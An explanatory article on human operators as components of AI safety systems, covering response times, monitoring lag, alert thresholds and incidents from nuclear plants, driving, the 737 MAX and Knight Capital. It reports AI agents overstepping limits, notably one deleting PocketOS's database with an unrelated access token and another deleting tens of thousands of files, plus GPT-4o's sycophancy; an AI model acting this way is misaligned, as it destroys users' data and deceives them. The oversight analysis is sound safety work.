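# Human operators as part of the system in AI safety design

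## What does it mean to count the operator as part of the system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system at work and correcting or stopping it when something goes wrong. Radiologists oversee software that reads scans, and air traffic controllers oversee software that predicts collisions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. A system's operator is the person who watches it as it runs and can correct it, stop it or take over from it.

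Safety engineers treat the operator as a component of the system, like a brake or a relief valve. Developers and regulators tend to bring the operator in last, as the safeguard that remains when the technical ones have failed. A component takes time to act, fails on some fraction of occasions and responds only to the inputs it receives. Nobody would certify a train without asking how quickly its brakes stop it, and a system that relies on an operator needs the same scrutiny. People vary more than brakes do, but they can also cope with situations that no designer thought of.

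### The control loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop. A thermostat uses the same kind of loop to hold a room at a set temperature: it measures, compares, acts and measures again. One of the paper's examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

The loop begins when the AI system acts. Here it highlights a region of the scan and attaches a probability of haemorrhage. Signals of that action then have to reach a person, on a screen, in a log or through an alarm. The radiologist interprets them, judging whether the output is wrong and how much harm the error could do, and then decides whether to override the output, let it stand or halt the tool. If the radiologist intervenes, say by rewriting the report, the correction changes the situation, which produces new signals, and the loop starts again.

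Any one of these steps can fail while the others work. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available in time and the person notices it and reads it correctly. Intervention needs someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that addresses the risk and is feasible with the time and resources available. A radiologist who spots a missed bleed cannot protect the patient without either the power to change the report or someone to call.

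### Drawing the boundary around machine and person

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe two ways to draw the system boundary for an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. In the first, the line is the system and the inspector checks its output from outside. In the second, the line and the inspector form a single system, and its output is whatever leaves the building. The factory is the same in both cases, but the second system is harder to assess because someone has to find out how many bad parts get past the inspector as well as how often the line makes them. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, doubt that any system has one correct boundary, and advise analysts to repeat the exercise with the boundary in several places.

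When the operator counts as part of the system, "a human will step in" is a claim about how one component will perform. The designer has to specify which faults the person will respond to, from which signals, within how many seconds, and with what human error probability (the engineers' term for the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task). The claim also needs evidence. Manheim and Homewood say that stating there is a human in the loop demonstrates nothing, and that a developer has to argue, risk by risk, why the supervision is sufficient.

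Measuring an AI system without its human operators can mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%, so the first required about a third more human work.

The person can be tested too. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI model that carries out tasks through many actions of its own, such as running commands or editing files. It can ask its user to approve these actions one at a time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command.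 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic wanted to make that classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real engineer would. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if their catch rate were tripled, the person approving commands would still miss more than half of the dangerous ones. The kind of thing a person has to check also seems to matter a good deal. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. After the study, Anthropic moved most users away from approving each action. It still advised them to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems on which customers depend, which assumes that they will be more careful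 than the testers were.

### In the loop and on the loop

The debate over autonomous weapons produced clear definitions of the two standard arrangements. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. In AI more generally, a person in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a person on the loop lets the system act but can intervene.

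The difference is clearest when the operator is absent or slow to respond. When the operator is in the loop, an unanswered request delays the work but causes no harm, whereas when the operator is on the loop, the action goes ahead unless the operator objects.

Popular usage blurs this. In *The End of the Loop*, a study of military AI, DiNapoli (2026) remarks on how reassured people are by having a place in or on the loop, whatever they can do there. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, they authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, they give the feedback that trains the model. The user of an AI agent may now have all three roles at once, while also trying to do their own work.

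Even an approver sees only part of what happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and therefore cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. People also move between the arrangements without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the tool's original default as asking before every file edit and every command, a clear case of a human "in the loop". According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose over the same span from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Experienced users had shifted from approving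 actions to watching the agent work, so a safety argument that assumes an approver would no longer describe what they do.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, before or while a system runs, such as a hard limit on what a program may delete. They use "oversight" for review after the event, such as an accident investigation, and for policy and governance work. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include a radiologist overriding a single output on the spot.

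The terms "oversight" and "control" overlap when applied to the operator. Manheim and Homewood's scheme doesn't separate them cleanly, because it includes an "active oversight" in which a person monitors in real time and triggers a control. Watching is probably best read as oversight, and the stop button as control. The difference between the two matters more than the terms, since a company that reads its logs every Friday has oversight, but this gives it no control over what its system does on a Tuesday.

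Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so even a conscientious operator is ineffective if their presence doesn't change the outcome.

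Their framework separates two layers. The task layer holds the job itself: the scan-reading tool, the emergency doctor who uses it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer holds whatever watches over that job, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, the software that flags suspicious ones and the hours set aside for the audit. These are roles, and one person may fill several. The oversight layer then divides into levels that work at different speeds:

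- Real-time oversight catches or overrides single outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to redesign or retraining, for instance when a model's accuracy drifts over months.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

An operator works at the real-time level and depends on the other levels, because some faults cannot be seen in any single case. At the real-time level, the operator must also work within the constraints of the task. In the framework's air traffic example, controllers cannot park or pause an aircraft while they think.

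Evidence for the framework is thin so far. Its developers filled in their own template for four fields, including hiring, where they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. That is a useful finding, but nobody has yet measured whether using the template reduces harm. The developers also concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

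### Four conditions for timely intervention

Williams and Yampolskiy approach the same loop from the study of industrial accidents. They argue that whether an operator steps in soon enough depends on four factors, and they give each a rough scale. The table shows their ratings for a robot vacuum cleaner and for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into producing hate speech.

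| Condition | What it measures | Robot vacuum | Tay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Time from the AI's output to its effect | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | How well people can see the system's state (0–5) | 3 | 1 |
| Attention | How often people look | Intermittent, weeks apart | Minutes apart |
| Correctability | How easily people can put a failure right (0–5) | 5 | 2 |

The ratings are Williams and Yampolskiy's own estimates, and the one for Tay's observability is a guess from outside Microsoft. They still help explain why Tay failed despite getting far more human attention than the vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner runs for weeks almost unattended, which is tolerable because its owner can reset it and it can do little damage. (In a footnote, the researchers add that a similar machine had since caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to free her,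 and that they had not expected such a robot to do that much harm.) Tay failed because its posts went out within seconds and its operators could not read them all.

Where the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend an added oversight component or monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial. This advice makes more sense if the added check comes before the system acts, since a second late observer is no better than the first. Their remedy for Tay is such a check, in which a person would have reviewed each post before it went out. That moves the operator from on the loop to in the loop and works by lengthening the delay, so the chatbot can post no faster than somebody can read. Where correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, they ask for a backup that does not use AI.

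Fatigue, poor communication, opaque models and unforeseen failures are usually studied separately, but the four conditions show why they belong to one problem. Fatigue lowers attention. Poor communication lowers observability when a warning arrives late or without its context, and correctability when the person who notices a fault cannot reach the person able to stop it. A model whose reasoning nobody can follow has low observability, however good the dashboard is. Unforeseen failures are hard both to notice and to correct, because nobody has built an alarm for them or rehearsed the remedy. AI agents will always have some unforeseen failures because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they are built for flexible use, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. An irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 also applies: the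 more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

All four problems also use up the same few minutes the operator has before the harm becomes permanent. A tired operator takes longer to notice a fault, a vague alert takes longer to decipher, and an unfamiliar fault takes longer to diagnose. Fixing only one of these problems may therefore achieve nothing. For example, if a fault does its damage in one minute, even an excellent explanation of the agent's behaviour that takes twenty minutes to produce will come too late to help.

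### An agent, its servers and one engineer

Computer operations are a convenient case for quantifying this. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes running servers as taking control actions that keep a system healthy. By that description, a company that hands the work to AI agents is installing control automation, much as a chemical plant does.

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers, restarting programs, editing settings and deleting old data, while one on-call engineer watches it. The agent makes six changes a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. An engineer in the loop would have ten seconds to read, understand and approve each change, with no time left for anything else. An engineer on the loop doesn't have to approve each change, but the agent keeps working while the engineer responds to a problem. If it takes two minutes to get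 from an alert to the stop button, the agent makes twelve more changes. The engineer can reverse most of them, but may not be able to undo a deletion.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for trials, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It responded by deleting the storage volume that held the database, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). That is shorter than the gap between two changes in the server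 example, so an engineer reading every line as it appeared would still have been on the previous one.

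## How long does a person need to respond?

The nine-second PocketOS deletion was too fast for anyone to stop by hand. For slower faults, an operator can prevent the harm only if this inequality holds:

> monitoring lag + response time + time for the intervention to take effect < time available

The time available runs from the start of a fault until it is too late to prevent the harm. Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, call this the process safety time. Part of it, the monitoring lag, passes before any information about the fault reaches the operator. The operator then needs time to notice, understand, decide and act, which is called the response time. The intervention also takes time to work, since a valve closes slowly and a car keeps moving after the driver brakes.

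*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to its inspectors, applies this arithmetic to nuclear plants. The operating company has to state how long the plant takes to detect a fault and alert the operator, and how late a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. The operator's work has to fit between the alert and that deadline. Engineers model the plant to find those limits and estimate how long the operator needs from task analysis, simulation or observation. ONR also recommends checking for "cliff edges", where a small delay would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one.

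An engineer watching a server agent has to notice the alert, understand which of the agent's changes caused it, and decide whether to stop the agent, reverse a change or wait. In practice these stages overlap. Beare, Crowe and colleagues note in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (1982) that reactor operators often act on symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, and use the plant's reaction to help them find one.

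### What designers assume

ONR expects a plant to need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault triggers its safety systems. During that time, operators should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly, but they may start one early or restore one that has failed.

The 30 minutes is what ONR calls a design principle, not a measurement of how long operators take. ONR bases it on the premise that people make most mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. In *Item B-17*, a study of whether to set time criteria for operators, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff similarly assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC opened the issue in 1978 and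 closed it in 2000 without a new requirement, partly because operator training and emergency procedures had improved. SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error probabilities, also uses a 30-minute threshold, giving credit for extra diagnosis time only if the operator has more than that.

A rule of this kind needs to specify when the time starts. In 2008 comments held by the NRC, a reviewer of an industry paper asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" European reactor regulators count from the event that starts the problem, while ONR counts from when the operator first gets an indication of it. If the alarm comes ten minutes after the event, the operator has 20 minutes to respond under the first rule and 30 under the second.

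ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, sees the fault directly and always has the same remedy, which is to stop. An operator who must choose between remedies needs longer, and one who has to walk to the equipment needs longer still. ONR cites international guidance that suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

American nuclear engineers have a more detailed scheme, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out the minimum times in its 1994 edition, which allow more time for rarer events:

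| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 min | 1 min + 1 min per manipulation | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 min | 3 min + 1 min per manipulation | 14 min |
| Rarer than once in 100 reactor-years | 20 min | 5 min + 1 min per manipulation | 26 min |

Diagnosis takes most of the time in every row. The figures come from simulator measurements and are set at the 95% level, so about one response in 20 should take longer. The American Nuclear Society has since revised the standard, and the current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

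Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor designer, think 30 minutes is too cautious. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would act 30 minutes after a break in the same coolant line, while American regulators had accepted 10 minutes for the plant on which the Korean design was based. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated accident worse and can force designers to add equipment. The added cost is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that a crew will diagnose the break in 10 minutes.

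In the process industries, the standards IEC 61511 (on automatic safety systems) and IEC 62682 (on alarms) govern how far a plant may rely on a person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) interprets both in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. HSE treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve or switch they operate as a single safety function. If the company claims that this function cuts a risk by more than a factor of ten, the function must meet the stricter requirements for a full safety system.

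HSE gives no minimum response time. Rajeshkumar M. (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, says that operators need 10 to 15 minutes to count as a valid layer of protection, though he accepts two minutes if testing and training show that operators can consistently respond that quickly. The 10-to-15-minute figure probably reflects industry custom. When the process safety time is as short as ten seconds, he considers automation mandatory.

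Drivers get far less time than reactor crews. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When a system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand unless the car or the system has failed severely.

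A car that holds its speed at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres during a ten-second warning. Braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The car therefore needs roughly 19 seconds and half a kilometre to stop, so its sensors or maps have to identify a planned hazard, such as the end of the motorway, at least that far ahead.

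The regulation requires the car to cope if the driver does not respond within ten seconds. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes the same approach. Its *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024) requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it, and it requires the vehicle to deal safely with a person who does neither.

### What the measurements show

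Beare and colleagues tested an early draft of the American nuclear standard on 24 groups of operators from three power companies, who worked through ten simulated emergencies. Most responses came within the draft's time limits. The draft allowed more time for some events than for others based on their severity, but response times showed no systematic relation to severity. The limited data on omissions also suggested that operators left out more than 5% of the required actions, so responding in time does not ensure that a crew does everything required.

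Driving has much more data. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or a visible hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The mean takeover times in 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

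The 520 figures don't establish that ten seconds is ample, because each is an average over a group of drivers. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much those averages differ and gives little information about the slowest person in any group. As *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) puts it, "Collisions are outliers." The drivers who crash are mostly among the slowest to respond, and a designer who plans for the average has made no provision for them.

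Conditions that slow the average driver also spread drivers further apart: Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times. The following differences in mean takeover time come from studies that compared two conditions directly:

- Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers took 1.00 second less on their second takeover than on their first.
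- A sound or vibration brought a response 1.41 seconds sooner than a purely visual request, though few studies tested this.
- Drivers with a generous time limit took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with a tight one.

The effect of practice is worrying for anyone who relies on these experiments, because an operator usually has no practice with a rare fault. Long time limits can skew the averages in the other direction. The slowest condition, at nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to. Almost all of the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

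The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) calls an action feasible if someone can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A single successful demonstration of a stop button therefore shows that using it in time is feasible, but not that operators can do so reliably.

### Taking the controls and understanding the scene

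A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues define takeover time as ending at the first brake or steering input, so it does not measure whether that input was right. Researchers sometimes record earlier movements, such as the driver's eyes returning to the road or hands reaching the wheel, but these don't measure what the driver knows about the traffic either.

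Understanding takes longer, and drivers seem to use extra time for it when they have it. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found that longer time limits led to slower but better takeovers. According to that review, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate, though this depends on the driver's state and the traffic.

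Under Regulation 157, a car treats its driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but not whether a driver who is awake has noticed a lorry behind the car.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a safety assessment gives too little weight to the time people need to understand a fault. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. They had to use a separate pair of cutout switches to end the cycle.

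In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS acting wrongly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

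Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail, move as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the force on the control column. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement, so the test left out the other alarms that the fault would set off.

On all three airline flights that the NTSB examined, a faulty sensor set off the stick shaker around take-off, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The crews also had alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS began to push the nose down only later, after the crews had retracted the flaps.

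The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several pushes before they noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches. The captain switched the system back on, saw the problem return and switched the system off again. They worked through three checklists and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered more than 20 pushes over six minutes, failed to counter the last few fully, and crashed into the Java Sea.

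After that crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure in which pilots use the cutout switches and leave them there. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, and then apparently used them. By then the aircraft was trimmed nose down, and the switches had disabled the electric trim that could have corrected it, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was working again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

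The first crew's survival proves that the response was feasible in the NRC's sense. Three flights are a tiny sample, but one success among them is hardly evidence that pilots could respond reliably. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers assess every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had said in a joint 2002 study that the existing methods needed improvement.

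### Four minutes at the servers

Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example, which looks after a company's servers, wrongly classes some files as obsolete and starts deleting them, and the last usable copy is gone after three minutes. The on-call engineer takes one minute to notice the alert, two to understand it and one to stop the agent. The response therefore takes four minutes, even if the alert arrives instantly and the stop button works at once. The engineer has only just understood the problem when the last copy disappears, so even a skilled engineer is no safeguard against this fault.

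Suppose the same engineer takes four minutes on average to respond, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and that response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With five minutes available, the engineer would be too late about 24% of the time, even though the average leaves a minute to spare. They would need nearly eight minutes to respond in time on 95% of occasions, and almost eleven for 99%. These figures are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own engineers, preferably with faults they weren't expecting.

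The crane driver's case suggests that the engineer could save time by pausing the agent as soon as the alert appears and spending the two minutes on diagnosis afterwards. Noticing the alert and stopping the agent take one minute each, which leaves one of the original three minutes for monitoring lag, a slow response and the pause to take effect. This works only if pausing itself does no serious harm and the engineer is willing to do it before knowing whether the alarm is real.

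## How late does the operator learn that something is wrong?

The engineer in the last example received an alert as soon as the agent began deleting files. Real operators often learn of a fault much later. This delay, the monitoring lag, can last from seconds to weeks.

### Where the delay comes from

Some of the lag comes from how often people check. If the engineer reads the agent's logs every ten minutes, and a fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the lag averages five minutes and can reach ten. If a company reviews its logs every Friday, the lag averages three and a half days.

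Reading only a sample of the record adds delay. Suppose a reviewer looks at one change in 50, picked at random, and a faulty agent gets every change wrong. On average the agent will have made 50 bad changes by the time the reviewer sees one, which takes just over eight minutes at six changes a minute. If only one change in ten is bad, the average delay is more than 80 minutes.

Automated monitors are faster, but they can also lag behind the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may finish before the system flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo completed actions. For some types of request, the system can send an alert but does not stop the agent. The alert contains only an identification number, which the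 developer's software must use to look up the category of concern, and sometimes no category is available. Someone then has to work out from the company's own records what the agent did, so the company may not understand the problem until long after the monitor flagged it.

Other faults are hard to see in any single case. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The first began on August 5, 2025, and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the bug worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of that model's requests. The complaints led Anthropic to investigate in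 late August, and it deployed a fix for this bug on September 4, 30 days after the bug began.

A small fault can go unnoticed for a long time because detecting it takes many graded answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally poor, and a bug raises the figure to 5.8%. A company would have to grade about 3,000 answers before the increase reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. In Anthropic's case, evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users sent to a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports conflicted. Privacy controls added to the delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company cannot simply remove these controls, because they protect users.

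An agent's record may also contain evidence of a fault that no one uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of systems with several AI agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent that needed information from a colleague messaged the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An operator who glanced at its status would have seen only that the colleague was slow to respond.

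An AI model annotated the study's sample, which contained only failed runs. The study therefore doesn't show how often similar evidence appears in successful runs. If it appears often, alerts based on it would produce many false alarms.

### Early alerts and false alarms

Suppose an automated check flags half of the server agent's changes when the agent is faulty, but also a tenth of them when it is working properly. The company can alert the engineer at the first flag or wait for several in a row. If each flag is independent of the others, the choice works out as follows:

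| Flags in a row before an alert | False alarms in an eight-hour shift | Average delay after a fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 minutes |

Each extra flag cuts false alarms about tenfold and at least doubles the delay. With the most sensitive setting, the engineer gets a false alarm every 100 seconds. With the least sensitive, the engineer gets one about every four shifts, but the average delay is longer than the three minutes the agent in the earlier example needed to delete the last usable copy of the files.

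A more accurate check would let the company send alerts sooner without causing more false alarms. If the check wrongly flagged only 1% of normal changes, the company could send an alert after two flags, which would cut the delay from five minutes to one and still cause about one false alarm in four shifts. How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on how disruptive each one is. A company might accept 26 a shift if each one only pauses the agent briefly, but not if each one wakes an engineer.

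### How much harm the delay allows

When a fault consists of many small harmful actions, a simple formula gives the exposure:

> harmful actions before the stop = action rate × (monitoring lag + response time)

The formula assumes that every action after the fault begins is harmful and that the stop takes effect at once. In the server example, the agent makes six changes a minute, the engineer checks the logs every ten minutes, and the response takes four minutes. The average is 6 × (5 + 4) = 54 harmful changes, and the worst case is 6 × (10 + 4) = 84. The company could try to reduce this in several ways:

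| Measure | Average harmful changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54 | 84 |
| Halve the response time, to two minutes | 42 | 72 |
| Halve the lag, by checking every five minutes | 39 | 54 |
| Halve the agent's speed, to three changes a minute | 27 | 42 |

Slowing the agent helps most because the action rate multiplies both delays. But it also halves the useful work the agent does all day, even though the fault may be rare, so a company might prefer to slow only deletions.

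Slowing the agent works less well if the alert depends on the number of actions. An alert that requires four flags in a row comes after 30 faulty changes on average, whatever the agent's speed. At six changes a minute, the agent makes another 24 while the operator responds, for a total of 54. At half that speed, it makes another 12, for a total of 42.

When an agent acts very quickly, no human can realistically respond in time. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's account of Claude Code deleting 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from a live project. The account comes from a Reddit post that its writer later deleted. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 540 files a second, so even with an instant alert and a four-second response, it would have deleted more than 2,000 files before the operator stopped it.

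### Correcting a system on old information

Old information can also lead an operator to make things worse. Suppose a company needs 100 servers and has 80. Every ten minutes, an engineer reads the server count on a dashboard that is ten minutes out of date, then adds or removes enough servers to close the gap.

| Minute | Servers running | Dashboard reading | Engineer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
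| 0 | 80 | 80 | Add 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | Add 20 |
| 20 | 120 | 100 | None |
| 30 | 120 | 120 | Remove 20 |
| 40 | 100 | 120 | Remove 20 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 | None |
| 60 | 80 | 80 | Add 20 |

The first correction solves the problem, but the engineer cannot see that yet and makes it again. An hour later the company is back where it started, and the cycle repeats. Each decision would have been right if the reading had been current. If the dashboard were 20 minutes out of date, the swings would grow, with the number of servers rising to 140 and then falling to 20.

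The engineer could wait for each correction to show up on the dashboard before making another. Closing only half the gap each time also works here. With the ten-minute delay, the number rises to 105 and then settles near 100. Both remedies make the engineer slower to correct a real fault, so even an operator who handles a long lag well loses time.

### Three failures and their timelines

In each of the following cases, somebody could have seen a sign of trouble before the harm began.

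| | Knight Capital, 2012 | ChatGPT update, 2025 | Course database, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 8:01 a.m., August 1 | Testers' doubts before launch | Between about 10 and 11 p.m., February 26 |
| Onset of harm | 9:30 a.m. | April 24, as the rollout began | About 11 p.m. |
| Recognition | Unusual positions seen at the market's opening; cause not yet known | By Sunday, April 27 | After the deletion had finished |
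| Stop | About 45 minutes after the opening | Partial fix late on April 27; full withdrawal took about 24 hours from April 28 | None; the command ran to completion |
| Damage | More than $460 million | Overly agreeable answers in a service with 500 million weekly users | Two and a half years of course data lost for about 24 hours |

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the firm's trading failure to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had already been filled. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

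Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the order router and included the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the disaster if it had had a procedure for including them in its monitoring.

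When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. The system made about 89,000 trades a minute, and the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. Since staff saw the positions almost at once, most of the 45 minutes was response time. They looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

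One attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. They had misdiagnosed the problem, while the engineer with the slow dashboard was misled by an old reading. In both cases, people tried to correct a system without knowing what state it was in. The name of the faulty code was in the unread emails, but nobody used them in the diagnosis.

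OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a subtler fault. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but formal evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI went ahead. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users too readily.

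OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and spent two days watching early usage and feedback before it recognised the problem. Late on Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. Restoring the previous version took about another day because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, which indicates the scale of exposure rather than the number of people harmed.

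The testers' doubts look more decisive in hindsight than they could have at the time. Testers probably have vague reservations about many updates that turn out well, so acting on every reservation would cause false alarms. OpenAI still judged that it had made the wrong call, and said it would block future launches on such evidence even when the metrics looked good.

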